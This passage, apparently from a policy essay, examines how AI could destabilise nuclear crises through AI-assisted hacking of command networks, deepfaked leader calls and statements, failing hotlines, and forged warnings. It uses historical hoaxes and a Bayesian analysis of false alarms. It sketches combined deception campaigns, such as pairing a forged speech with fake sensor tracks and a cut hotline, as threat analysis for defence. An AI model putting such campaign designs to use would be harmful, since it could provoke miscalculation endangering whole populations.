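Lindsay also doubted that terrorists or other non-state groups would have much capability, but this judgment is becoming outdated faster than the rest. In July AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would be freely available in the first half of 2027. AISI cautions that the finding doesn't predict whether open models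 will match the most recent advances. Even with such a model, a small group would lack the intelligence on the target that a state can collect. It might still break into a military supplier or a support system, and a nuclear-armed government might blame another state.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Linux is an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. Anthropic (2026) has begun offering its models and engineers to the defenders of power grids, water systems and government networks. The company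 concedes that its earlier effort found many vulnerabilities but has not yet reduced the risk enough.

There may be no overall answer to whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors the defender and nine that it favors the attacker. He added 48 propositions that other scholars had gathered about the character of cyber conflict, and asked how AI might change each. His preliminary assessment is that AI would improve some aspects, hinder others and leave some unchanged. He also notes that people mean different things by the balance, including the cost of attack and defense, the damage done, and the incentive to attack at all. The incentive matters most for crisis stability. A technology that helps defenders more than attackers gives both sides less reason to strike.

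Several of Lohn's arguments for the defensive side apply unusually well to NC3. Defenders choose their network's layout and can observe it, and an attacker has to get through every layer. A military can also give an AI model its own designs and source code and have it attack an exact copy of the network, which an outsider cannot do. The red-team exercise with Mythos was this kind of test. If the owners fixed the flaws it found, the systems are now safer.

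Two arguments from the offensive list apply just as well here, that defense requires reliability and that it involves more bureaucracy. A company can install an update overnight and reverse it if something breaks. A nuclear force can't take that chance with the link that carries launch orders, because a faulty repair would damage the "always" side of the always/never requirement. Testing takes time, and meanwhile AI continues to find flaws. Martin reports a similar view about defense in general from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, who thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so automated defenses will struggle to keep pace. An automated defender that wrongly disconnects a company's server causes inconvenience, but the same mistake in a nuclear command center could look like the start of an attack.

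Old equipment is especially exposed. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology on a large scale. A published patch protects those who install it, but it can also show attackers where to look in systems that nobody has updated. A nuclear force that relies on commercial products their makers no longer support faces this risk without getting patches for its own systems.

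Nuclear-armed states will not share the defensive gains equally. American companies make the strongest models and Washington has some say in who uses them, whereas a country such as North Korea would have to rely on models it could download or steal. It would also have fewer engineers to make the repairs. AI therefore seems likely, at least at first, to widen the gap in cyber strength that worries Lindsay most.

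## Forged orders and forged messages between leaders

An attacker who can't break into a nuclear command network might try to deceive the people who use it. AI can imitate a leader's voice and face from the many recordings available. A fake aimed at the public only has to convince its audience, but one sent within or between governments usually also has to pass a verification procedure. These procedures are strict for launch orders, much looser for calls to officials, and uneven for messages between leaders.

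### A forged launch order

A cloned voice is of little use for forging an American launch order, because the procedure doesn't let anyone act on a voice alone. The code on the president's card is a secret shared in advance, so an impostor can't work it out from speeches or interviews. Launch crews never hear the president and see only an encrypted text. The Washington think tank CSIS notes that strong cryptography protects the integrity of such messages, so a recipient can tell if someone has altered one.

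The two-key rule also helps, because one officer who fell for a fake couldn't launch a silo missile alone. But the crews all compare codes from the same message and don't investigate the order independently, so a forgery with the right stolen codes would satisfy all of them.

Forging an order therefore depends mainly on theft, insiders and hacking, and deepfakes add little. The Navy's rule from the 1990s that crews confirm any unexpected order through a second source gives some protection against forged orders, even if an intruder controls the first source.

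A deepfake would be more useful before the president decides than afterward. If a faked call helped convince the president that an attack had begun, the president would read out the real code, and every later check would correctly confirm that the order was genuine. An impostor might find it easier to pose as a foreign leader telephoning during the crisis than as an adviser in the emergency conference, because joining the conference would require access to a secure line.

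Other nuclear-armed states publish much less about their procedures. If any of them still relies on a commander recognizing the leader's voice, AI has badly weakened that safeguard.

### A forged call to an official or commander

Launch codes do not protect most government business. In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name marco.rubio@state.gov to pose as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to the State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio*, the impostor contacted at least five people: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, whom Fortune (2025) identifies as a senator. At least two of them got voicemails, and one got a text message inviting them to talk on Signal. Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* (2025) describes the voice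 as artificially generated.

According to Capital Brief, the cable gave the aim as "gaining access to information or accounts", and the authorities did not know who was responsible. There is no public evidence that the impostor gained access to either. The impostor did reach the phones of senior people in several governments without breaking into the State Department, and the department had to warn all its embassies and consulates. Signal's encryption did not prevent the impersonation because it protects what two accounts send each other, while users can choose any display name.

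Impostors were deceiving senior leaders long before they had AI. *Playing Telephone* (Walker 2022) lists about 20 successful hoaxes on presidents, ministers and other senior figures since 2003. Two Russian comedians, Vovan and Lexus, carried out most of them, and they deny rumors that they work with Russian intelligence. In March 2022 someone claiming to be an aide at the Ukrainian embassy emailed a British government department, which forwarded the message to the Ministry of Defence. The defense secretary, Ben Wallace, then joined a video call with someone posing as Ukraine's prime minister. The British government blamed the Russian state. *‘Stuttering John’ Prank Call to Trump May Be Funny* (Kelleher 2018) describes a comedian whose call reached President Trump on Air Force One.

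Walker concludes that the failures up to 2022 were mostly procedural, and that AI would make later hoaxes more convincing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) attributes an earlier hoax to a deepfake: a July 2020 call to Poland's President Duda from someone posing as the UN secretary-general. Walker lists the same call as an ordinary hoax, which seems more likely given the technology of the time.

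A call like these to a military commander could not release a weapon that needs codes, but it might persuade the commander to reveal where forces are, move them or raise their readiness. An opponent could notice and misread any of these actions. Walker catalogued only calls to political figures, so we can't tell from her list how often commanders would be fooled.

### The call to Pakistan's president

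One of the most dangerous hoaxes on record involved two nuclear-armed states, India and Pakistan, and as far as anyone knows, it did not use AI. On November 28, 2008, two days after gunmen began their attacks on Mumbai, a man telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, claimed to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and threatened military action. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the president's staff had skipped the usual checks because tension was so high.

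Pakistan then put its air force on its highest alert and sent up fighters with live ammunition. Security officials talked of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. A diplomat with knowledge of the calls told Reuters that Dawn's account was true. The alarm lasted about 24 hours and eased after Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, phoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night and he denied making the call.

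The usual procedure, which would probably have exposed the hoax, was to write down the number and the message, consult the foreign ministry, involve the embassy and call back. *India dismisses hoax call claim* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2008) reports that Pakistan's information minister insisted the call came from "a verified official phone number" of India's foreign ministry. Indian officials hinted that someone had manipulated the caller ID. If so, calling the number back would have reached the real ministry. The same caller tried to reach Rice, but American checks stopped him.

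Even the real ministry could give a wrong answer. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, based on leaked US cables, reports that an Indian official told American diplomats on December 1 that Mukherjee had telephoned Zardari. She corrected herself two days later. The US ambassador suspected that she had seen talking points prepared in case Zardari called and had assumed that the conversation took place.

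According to The Hindu, Dawn later identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant using a mobile phone in a Karachi prison cell. The attack required only a telephone, although Lindsay may well be right to doubt that terrorists could do much against a nuclear command network.

AI might not have made the hoax much more convincing. Zardari and Mukherjee had met informally but, according to the Indian official's corrected account, had never spoken by phone, so Zardari had little to compare the voice with. Walker similarly says that leaders in general tend to overestimate how well they know each other. AI would help an impostor more when the leaders talk often, when the call is on video, or when the conversation is long.

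### How hotlines work, and who has them

Governments try to avoid such mistakes with hotlines, permanent links reserved for urgent communication. Washington and Moscow set up the first in 1963. Miller (2020) explains in *Nuclear Hotlines* that the Cuban missile crisis had shown that the two governments could not communicate effectively in moments of great danger. Crypto Museum's *Hotlines* notes that the link was originally a teleprinter line and never had the red telephones of popular belief. It now carries a secure form of email over satellites and fiber-optic cables. Text has a new advantage because it gives an AI no voice or face to imitate. A forger would have to get into the link itself, whereas the hoaxes in Walker's list all went over ordinary phone or video calls.

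*Atlas of Crisis Communications* (Walker and Facini, 2022) uses public information to map the crisis communication lines between nuclear-armed states. The table shows these lines as of July 2022.

| States | Main lines | What was known of their condition |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | Leaders (1963); space; cyber; military line for Ukraine (2022) | Leaders' line modernized several times |
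| United States and Britain | Several secure channels | Very likely exist, with few public details |
| Russia and Britain; Russia and France | Leaders | Cold War agreements modeled on the US-Soviet line |
| United States and China | Leaders (1997); defense telephone (2008); space; cyber | Leaders' line apparently never used; defense line rarely used |
| Russia and China | Leaders; defense ministries (2008) | Defense line reportedly used |
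| United States and India | Leaders and national security advisers (2015) | A rare dedicated line between friendly states |
| India and Pakistan | Military chiefs (1971); prime ministers (1997); foreign ministries (2004) | Military line upgraded; prime ministers' line unclear; foreign ministries' line thought obsolete |
| India and China | Leaders (2010); armies (2018); foreign ministers (2021) | A further military line may never have opened |
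| Russia and Israel | Military line for Syria (2015) | Effectively ended |

The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, and the atlas lists lines for only ten of them. Some of the other pairs are allies with plenty of ways to talk, and some governments may have secret lines. But the atlas shows no line between North Korea and any other nuclear-armed state, including the United States, a pairing Lindsay considers especially dangerous. India and Pakistan set up their foreign ministry line to clear up nuclear incidents and misunderstandings, but experts assume it no longer works.

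### How a hotline fails without a forgery

A hotline helps only if someone answers it. The US-China leaders' line stayed silent in 1999, when NATO accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In *Securing the Signal*, Steins (2025) adds that China refused to respond in 2023 after a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted over the United States, and argues that silence can be a deliberate tactic. A Chinese working paper on nuclear risk supports better communication only after broader security conditions improve, which would delay hotlines until the need for them is lowest.

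Distrust can also ruin a communication line even when both sides know who is sending the messages. American and Russian forces in Syria used such a line to keep out of each other's way, and it worked at first. Later, Steins writes, Russia began to use it for vague threats, and each side came to doubt what the other said. Russia eventually warned the Americans to leave a position before an attack. The Americans replied that they were staying, but the Russians misread the reply and the attack went ahead, causing dozens of Russian casualties.

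Blockage is a more technical problem. Hackers could disable a link, and so could an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics and can come from a nuclear explosion or a special weapon. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran an exercise in Geneva about such failures. Diplomats, policy experts and technologists played four fictional nuclear-armed countries in a crisis that began with damage to undersea cables. As more links failed, the players found it harder to tell deception from technical faults. Some turned to social media and public speeches, which the others had reason to distrust. Using intermediaries helped confirm messages but took time.

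These findings are preliminary and come from a single exercise, whose organizers are promoting their own hotline design. They fit the 2008 hoax, in which people under pressure abandoned the safe procedure and the correction eventually came through a third country. They also suggest that an attacker could first cut the secure line, so that leaders fall back on channels where a deepfake might work.

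### Proposals for a channel leaders could trust

Steins proposes remedies for the failures he describes. For threats and silence, he suggests voluntary rules, such as a promise to answer at any hour, and regular use of the lines to keep people familiar with them. He wants a mesh network to prevent blockage, so that stations can relay messages for one another and route around a broken one. He also proposes biometric checks against deepfakes, in which the device would scan a fingerprint, eye, face or voice before sending a message.

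Biometrics are the least convincing part of the package. Steins rates voiceprints as having the highest risk of misuse, which makes sense because AI can copy voices. He rates iris and retinal scans as more secure but somewhat harder for rival states to agree on. Even with better scanners, the sending government would control its own device, so the other side would have to trust that government not to tamper with the scan. A cryptographic key can already show that a message came from the right government's device. A scan would add evidence about who was using the device, which might matter during a coup but would otherwise be less useful.

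In *Lost Signals*, written for IST, Murphy (2026) asks whether leaders can still trust hotlines when they need them most. Her recommendations are political as well as technical.

IST's own design is CATALINK, a text-message system meant for all nuclear-armed states instead of just two. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes three parts:

- **The Puck** is a simple device on which a leader writes and reads messages.
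- **The Broker** chooses a route for each message. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* says it can switch among satellites, commercial networks, fiber-optic lines and radio.
- **The ROCCS** is a permanently active mesh network to fall back on when the other routes fail.

The designers deal with mistrust by publishing the code and letting each state build its own devices with parts from suppliers it trusts. They want the code to be simple enough for users to know what every line does, and they plan to back the hardware and software with mathematical proofs. This seems sensible when AI models can find thousands of flaws. However, a mistake in the shared design could appear in every state's device.

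The Puck would deliver messages "in minutes". This is fast enough for a crisis that lasts days, but a president who has under ten minutes to respond to an apparent attack might complete one exchange at best.

The European Leadership Network argues that CATALINK is past the conceptual stage and that nuclear-armed states could evaluate it without changing their policies or arsenals. Switzerland and Germany, which have no nuclear weapons, support it with money and diplomacy. IST says CATALINK needs most of the nuclear-armed states, and ideally all of them, to take part. IST's 2026 brief still describes what will happen "once states express interest".

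### What authentication leaves unsolved

Good authentication makes deepfakes nearly harmless for launch orders, because crews only need to establish whether the order came from the proper source. A leader who receives a message from a rival needs to know much more, including whether it is true. Steins suggests preset signals such as "No launch detected". A code could prove that such a signal came from Moscow, but the Russian president might be lying or might have faulty sensors. Authentication could even make a lie more persuasive, since the recipient would no longer suspect a forger.

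Chatham House argues in a discussion of nuclear miscommunication that even a reliable channel helps only if both sides want a resolution. Hostile governments may also misread a genuine message because of what they already believe about each other or because of a poor translation, and better cryptography would not prevent this.

Authentication also protects only the people who use it. Walker notes that leaders have become used to quick conversations by phone, Zoom and WhatsApp. This is convenient for allies in ordinary times, but it also makes unexpected calls seem normal to officials. Stricter screening can stop an impostor, but it can also delay a real foreign minister with an urgent warning. The American officials accepted that risk when they blocked the false Mukherjee, unlike the Pakistani staff.

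Regular use of a secure line would also help leaders identify forged messages sent through other channels. If India and Pakistan had always sent serious warnings over an authenticated link, Zardari's staff could have treated a threat by ordinary telephone as probably false simply because nothing had arrived on the link. That inference fails if leaders often use other channels, because the absence of a message on the link is then only weak evidence of forgery.

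## Fake statements by leaders in public during a crisis

A fake video of a leader can spread on social media without passing any of the checks that protect launch orders and hotlines. It can affect a crisis even if it doesn't fool the president, who can often learn the truth with one phone call. If enough other people believe it for a few hours, the president may have to respond to what they do in that time.

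### Routes to a nuclear decision

Public anger can narrow a leader's choices even when the leader knows it is based on something false. In February 2019, a terrorist attack killed more than 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. India responded with airstrikes, and both India and Pakistan mobilized. Leaders on both sides used Twitter to rally support, and Mishra, writing for the European Leadership Network, argues that they then felt they had to manage public expectations as well as the crisis. A fake video of one leader mocking the dead would have added to that pressure.

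A fake statement can also enter the first intelligence reports. When sensors pick up a possible attack, American officials look for confirmation elsewhere. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) says they might check recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news. An analyst might pass on a clip with a note that nobody has verified it. If others cut the note when they shorten the report, the president's advisers hear only that a foreign leader has announced a strike.

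A fake could also affect nuclear decisions indirectly, through allies, markets or military units, though these routes are hypothetical. A forged announcement that Washington was abandoning an ally might lead that ally to mobilize. A forged declaration of war could start a run on the banks, and an opponent might mistake the government's emergency measures for preparations to fight. If crews believed a fake and dispersed their mobile missile launchers, the opponent's satellites would detect a real movement of nuclear forces, and proving the statement false would not explain what the launchers were doing.

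Fakes also make it easier for people to dismiss a real statement or recording as fake, an advantage called the liar's dividend. A leader could threaten nuclear use on video, wait for the effect and then disown the recording. A government could also mistake a rival's genuine warning for a forgery and ignore it. A government that thinks such statements are forged won't be deterred by the rival's threats or reassured by its promises not to attack.

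A case from August 2026 shows how this doubt might build up. gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) describes research by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, on AI-made videos of two lawmakers calling for surrender. Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels spread the videos, which drew about 130,000 views in two weeks. The article suggests that even half-convinced viewers may later distrust the lawmakers' real statements, which is plausible, but the view count doesn't measure that effect.

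### Lin's scenarios and Dumbacher's argument

Herb Lin, an analyst and former member of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board, warns in the Bulletin's *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* that language models can produce enormous quantities of misleading text and, increasingly, images and videos. Their users also need far less expertise than earlier propagandists did, so more people can try.

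Lin then presents three hypothetical scenarios of nuclear escalation. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, says that AI worsens them by shaping perceptions, contaminating intelligence and destabilizing signaling, which is how nuclear states indicate their intentions to one another. For example, a population might believe that an attack had already taken place, or altered satellite data might reach an analyst. A leader might also announce that an alert was only an exercise while forged statements contradicted the announcement, leaving the rival to guess which was policy.

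In article passages republished by the Genetic Literacy Project (2026), Lin claims that a flood of plausible but false leads overloads analysts, who have to treat each lead as potentially meaningful. This can happen even if no single fake is very good. If a hundred clips arrived every hour and each took five minutes to check, the work would occupy more than eight analysts full time. Lin also claims that synthetic content shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, often with more impact than traditional intelligence. This is much harder to support, because although fakes have reached large audiences, no public case shows one outweighing intelligence in a government's assessment of a nuclear threat.

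Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more specific about how a false belief could lead to a launch. Her article in Foreign Affairs has roughly these premises:

1. AI makes convincing fakes easy to produce, and they reach leaders directly. President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them.
2. American and Russian forces are ready to launch on warning, so a leader may have only minutes to judge whether an attack has begun.
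3. Officials who check a warning consult public sources as well as secret ones, so a fake could seem to confirm it.
4. People with an average knowledge of AI tend to defer to its output, so advisers may not catch an error.
5. A US president can order a launch without consulting anyone, and nobody can recall a missile in flight.

She concludes that deceiving a president for even a few minutes could be disastrous.

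The premises about launch authority and short deadlines are sound, although Dumbacher notes that a president may wait until a weapon has landed. The premise about the use of public sources is weaker. A video can't make a radar show incoming missiles, so on its own it would have to persuade officials to disregard sensors that detect nothing. It is more dangerous when the sensors do detect something. For example, Dumbacher writes that after watching a deepfake, an American leader might mistake a Russian missile test for an attack, or Chinese live-fire exercises for an assault on US allies.

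Deference to machines is largely a separate problem from deepfakes. It is most relevant to AI software that interprets warning data and might hallucinate an attack. Someone who trusts such software too readily may still be suspicious of a video on social media. To address both problems, Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning, have intelligence agencies label synthetic material and perhaps require time for professionals to validate the information behind a launch decision. She argues that accuracy should take precedence over speed because the United States could still retaliate after an attack.

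### What the known fakes did

The best-known fakes of wartime leaders come from Russia's war against Ukraine. In March 2022, a few weeks after the invasion, a deepfake showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Hackers put it on the website of a Ukrainian television channel, and it spread widely on social media. Zelensky denied it the same day in his own video, and no Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of it.

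In June 2023 hackers broke into Russian radio and television stations and broadcast a fake address in which President Putin declared martial law and a general mobilization. The Kremlin announced the same day that the stations had been hacked. Uttryck Magazine (2025) says that some Russians followed the address's evacuation orders, whereas Dumbacher says only that people believed the mobilization was real. If people left their homes, the address had a larger effect than the Zelensky video, but there is no sign that it affected Russian forces.

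The evidence from the India-Pakistan fighting of May 2025 is thinner. *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia*, a Modern Diplomacy opinion article by Adan Mirza, a doctoral candidate in Islamabad, describes a deepfake of Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat that went viral before anyone debunked it. It also describes fake audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, which people shared after India struck the Nur Khan airbase on May 10. An Indian analyst would have had good reason to take such a recording seriously. But Mirza doesn't say who established that it was fake, how many people heard it or whether either government reacted. Without confirmation from a fact-checker or a major news outlet, Mirza's account of the audio remains an allegation.

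A much better documented case came in November 2026, when hackers imitated official warnings instead of a leader. The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* (2026) reports that the first false messages appeared on Ukraine's Air Alert app at about 10:48 p.m. on November 1. They warned of radiation, chemical hazards, street fighting in Kyiv and an imminent strike with the Oreshnik, a Russian missile that can carry nuclear warheads. *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps to spread fake nuclear attack warnings* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the app had 6.6 million active users in January. A reporter for Antoniuk's news service received several of the alerts and thought they appeared genuine, including the app's familiar voice.

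About three hours later, users of the Russian emergencies ministry's app received a false warning that nuclear warheads were on their way. The same warning appeared in at least ten regions and on the ministry's messaging channels. This forgery was careless, since the text contained profanity and named a Ukrainian drone for shooting down other drones as the delivery system.

Neither hack is known to have involved AI, and neither seems to have caused much panic. AsiaOne's *Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Kyiv residents who quickly guessed that the messages were false. Ukraine's air force soon denied them and noted that they were in Russian, although official communications must be in Ukrainian. Both governments could still reach the public through sirens and other channels. Different groups claimed the two attacks, but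 Reuters could not verify who was responsible.

If real missiles had hit Kyiv that night, residents would have found the nuclear warning much harder to dismiss. This was plausible, because a local ceasefire was just expiring and Ukrainian authorities had warned of another large Russian strike within days.

### The false story that drew a nuclear threat

A crude fake can be enough to provoke a nuclear threat. In December 2016 the website AWDNews published an invented story under a headline in which Israel's defense minister threatened to destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent ground troops into Syria. Dawn noticed that the first paragraph contradicted the headline by attributing the threat to a former defense minister, Moshe Ya'alon.

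Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Asif, nevertheless replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too" (Taipei Times, 2016). Israel's defense ministry responded the next day that Ya'alon had never made the threat. Ali Sarwar Naqvi, a retired Pakistani diplomat, said that Asif should have verified the source and consulted the foreign ministry (The Times of Israel, *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*). Asif eventually deleted the tweet, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organization. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that an analyst at the security company FireEye later linked the website to an Iranian influence operation.

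There was no crisis between the two countries at the time, and the exchange had no known effect on their forces. NTI warns that a similar mistake during a nuclear standoff could be disastrous. One reason is that Asif's reply was authentic, so Israeli officials who checked its source would have confirmed that the threat came from Pakistan's defense minister. The story's mistake about who held the Israeli post might have alerted a careful reader, but a forger with a language model could easily have corrected it.

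### Russia's "dirty bomb" claims

Governments can also spread falsehoods without forging anything. On October 23, 2022, Russian state media reported that Ukraine had nearly finished a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material, and planned to blame Russia for the blast. Antelava's *Russia's disinformation dirty bomb and spy dramas in the Arctic* traces the story to an article on the website of RIA Novosti, a state news agency. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's “dirty bomb” disinformation, annotated*, there was never any evidence for the claim.

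Senior Russian officials then took up the accusation. CSIS's *Six Days in October* recounts that the defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts that same day. On October 24 a Russian general said Russian forces were preparing to operate in a radioactive environment. Putin repeated the accusation on October 26, the day he oversaw an annual nuclear exercise. The urgent warnings ended abruptly after October 28.

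Polina Sinovets considered the Ukrainian crisis extremely dangerous and has compared it to the Cuban missile crisis. In her account, summarized in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists newsletter (2026), Russian forces were close to collapse and Putin used the story to justify in advance a possible nuclear strike on the battlefield. Drollette adds that Sinovets thinks Putin wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro River. Russia announced its withdrawal from the city of Kherson on November 9 and declared it complete two days later.

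CSIS is less certain about the motive. It considers five explanations, some of which could be true together: Russia was preparing to use nuclear weapons, making a veiled threat, sincerely afraid of a dirty bomb, trying to frighten its own public, or distracting attention from something else. Preparation for nuclear use fits much of the evidence, but so does sincere fear. CSIS finds the veiled threat less convincing because Russia made no clear demands and American officials saw no unusual movement of Russian nuclear forces. Sinovets's account combines preparation with intimidation, and CSIS's evidence supports preparation better than intimidation.

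Drollette also says the campaign used deepfakes, but the CSIS chronology records only calls, letters and public statements by real officials. Better forgery detection would not have helped with those. The Western governments knew they were talking to Shoigu and rejected what he told them. They also avoided escalating the crisis. The United States responded almost entirely with statements and private diplomacy, which gave Russia no military movement to misread.

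Other false information was circulating at the same time. *Another Crazy Train* (Lewis and Stein, 2022) criticized reports that a "nuclear weapons convoy" was heading for Ukraine. Poor analysis of public information was enough to cause the scare.

Liang (2026), in *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims*, reports that Russia made a similar accusation again in February 2026, when one of its intelligence services accused France and Britain of considering giving nuclear weapons to Ukraine. This time the most senior officials did not repeat the claim, and Russia had suffered no major battlefield setback. If such accusations continue, Western governments might learn to ignore them, including one that precedes an attack.

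### How far the record reassures

Sceptics can point out that the best-known fakes were denied within about a day and that none is known to have changed a nuclear decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* expresses a related doubt in its title. Even a perfect deepfake can't launch a missile, and the people who can launch one usually have other information.

However, the corrections relied heavily on circumstances that may not recur. Zelensky was alive and able to answer on video, and the Ukrainian and Russian authorities had other working channels for contradicting the false alerts. If a leader were dead, in hiding or cut off, replying would be difficult or impossible. In a public used to deepfakes, some people would also suspect that the denial was fake.

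Detection software is only a partial substitute for a credible denial. When a video appeared to show an Iranian attack on an Israeli nuclear site, the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) ran it through a detection tool from Hive, which rated it 98.4% likely to be AI-generated. A score for one video doesn't show how often the tool misses fakes or rejects real footage, and an official deciding whether to trust it would need to know both. The clip had circulated since at least March 8, and people were still sharing it in late September.

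Some fakes are edited from real recordings. Lead Stories' *EDITED Video Falsely Shows Xi Refusing To Shake Hands With Putin* (2026) traces a supposed snub at a November summit to altered footage from August. Finding the original footage is stronger evidence of a fake than a score from detection software, but it takes time and is impossible when the whole scene is fabricated.

Known fakes are a poor guide to a fast crisis, mainly because leaders would have less time to deny a fake. A same-day denial is quick enough in a war that has lasted years, but too slow for a president facing an apparent missile attack. Most known fakes also seem to have been meant to damage morale or cause alarm, so their failure to affect nuclear forces is weak evidence that a fake designed to do so would fail during a real military alert. The record may also be incomplete, because victims of a successful fake, like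 victims of cyber intrusions, might well keep quiet about it.

The number of cases is also small. Even if ten independent, comparable fakes had no effect on any nuclear decision, the true rate of such effects could still be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The real rate is surely far lower, but the reason to think so is that nuclear commands have their own sensors and procedures, which a public video doesn't affect.

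Experience may make people harder to fool. The Kyiv residents who dismissed the nuclear alert had lived through more than four years of war. But the same skepticism could lead people to ignore a real warning.

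## How much false information should change a leader's judgment

Sensor data would normally expose a forged video of a leader announcing an attack, and a call over a hotline could expose false sensor data. An attacker who managed to forge the video, falsify the sensor data and disable the hotline would remove both checks.

Shanahan mentions two parts of such a campaign: deepfakes of leaders, and disinformation that language models tailor to distort strategic warning indicators, the signs that a rival is preparing for war. Combined with an intrusion, the campaign might begin during a tense week with a forged speech in which the rival's president announces a strike. Minutes later, false missile tracks would appear at a center that combines satellite and radar data, and nobody would answer when the leader tried the hotline. The speech and the tracks would make each other more believable. The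 rival could not use the hotline to deny the attack, and the silence might even look like further confirmation, since a real attacker would also have reason to cut the line.

There is no public record of anyone attempting all three against a nuclear-armed state. Hackers have combined an intrusion with a deepfake on a smaller scale, as when they put the fake Zelensky surrender video on a television channel's website. Doing all three together would be much harder, because every part would have to work within the same few minutes, and one uncompromised radar or working telephone could expose the deception.

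### What a second report is worth

Warning systems use independent confirmation because two unrelated sources seldom make the same mistake at the same time. Bayes' rule quantifies the benefit. It gives the probability that a claim is true after new evidence arrives, based on the probability before the evidence (called the prior), how often the evidence appears when the claim is true, and how often it appears when the claim is false.

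Suppose a leader thinks, before any alarm, that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000. Each warning source detects every real attack, but it also raises an alarm 2% of the time when there is none. These numbers are illustrative, because outsiders don't know the real error rates and nobody can measure the initial chance of an attack.

Now imagine 100,000 such moments. In 100 of them an attack is under way, and the source reports every one. In the other 99,900 there is no attack, but the source raises a false alarm in 2% of them, or 1,998. A leader who sees one report is therefore in one of 2,098 moments, of which only 100 are real, so the chance of an attack is about 4.8%. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

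P(attack | report) = (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.048

Alarms from a source with a 2% false-alarm rate are correct far less than 98% of the time, because attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

A second, independent source would also raise a false alarm in only 2% of the 1,998 moments when the first one did, or about 40. If both sources report an attack, the leader is in one of about 140 moments, 100 of which are real attacks, so the chance of an attack is about 71%.

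This large jump depends on the two reports being independent. Suppose that when there is no attack, someone has forged both reports 1% of the time. That adds 999 false alarms to the 40 that arise by coincidence, and the chance of an attack falls to about 9%.

| What the leader sees | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 100 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
| Two independent reports | 100 | 40 | 71% |
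| Two reports, with a 1% chance that someone forged both | 100 | 1,039 | 9% |
| The same two, plus a third report that the forger could not touch | 100 | 21 | 83% |

More sensors do not help if the forger controls them all. Ten agreeing reports would still leave the chance of an attack at about 9%, because nearly all the remaining false alarms are forgeries. If one more source, outside the forger's reach, also reported an attack, the chance would rise to 83%, even if that source were no more accurate than the others. If that source reported nothing, the leader could rule out an attack in this simple model, which assumes that no source misses one.

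Even a 1 in 2,500 risk of forgery would double the number of false alarms and lower the figure for two reports from 71% to 56%.

A single cause can corrupt several sources even if no one forges anything. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that a realistic training tape, like the one that caused the 1979 false alarm at NORAD, would by design supply all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Comparing the data streams could not have exposed the tape, so someone had to check outside the sensor data. Lin thinks an AI system that combined all the warning sensors would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack. That seems right for a system that receives only the tape's data, though designers could give it a direct line to each radar site.

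### What a forged speech adds

The forged speech instead raises the prior, which is the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack before any sensor reports one. Suppose a leader believes the speech and raises that estimate to 1 in 20. If the leader also assumes that the sensors are independent, two reports of an attack raise it to more than 99%.

If the leader allows for a 1% chance of forged reports, the chance of an attack is still about 84%. But a crisis also gives rivals more reason to interfere with the warning system, so 1% may be too low. At 10%, the chance of an attack drops to about 34%. These figures aren't forecasts, but they show how much the result depends on the leader's estimate of how likely it is that someone has got into the system, which no sensor can provide.

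AI makes intrusion easier, which is a reason to raise that estimate, but not by much, because a convincing false warning still requires secret knowledge of the target.

### Two ways to be wrong

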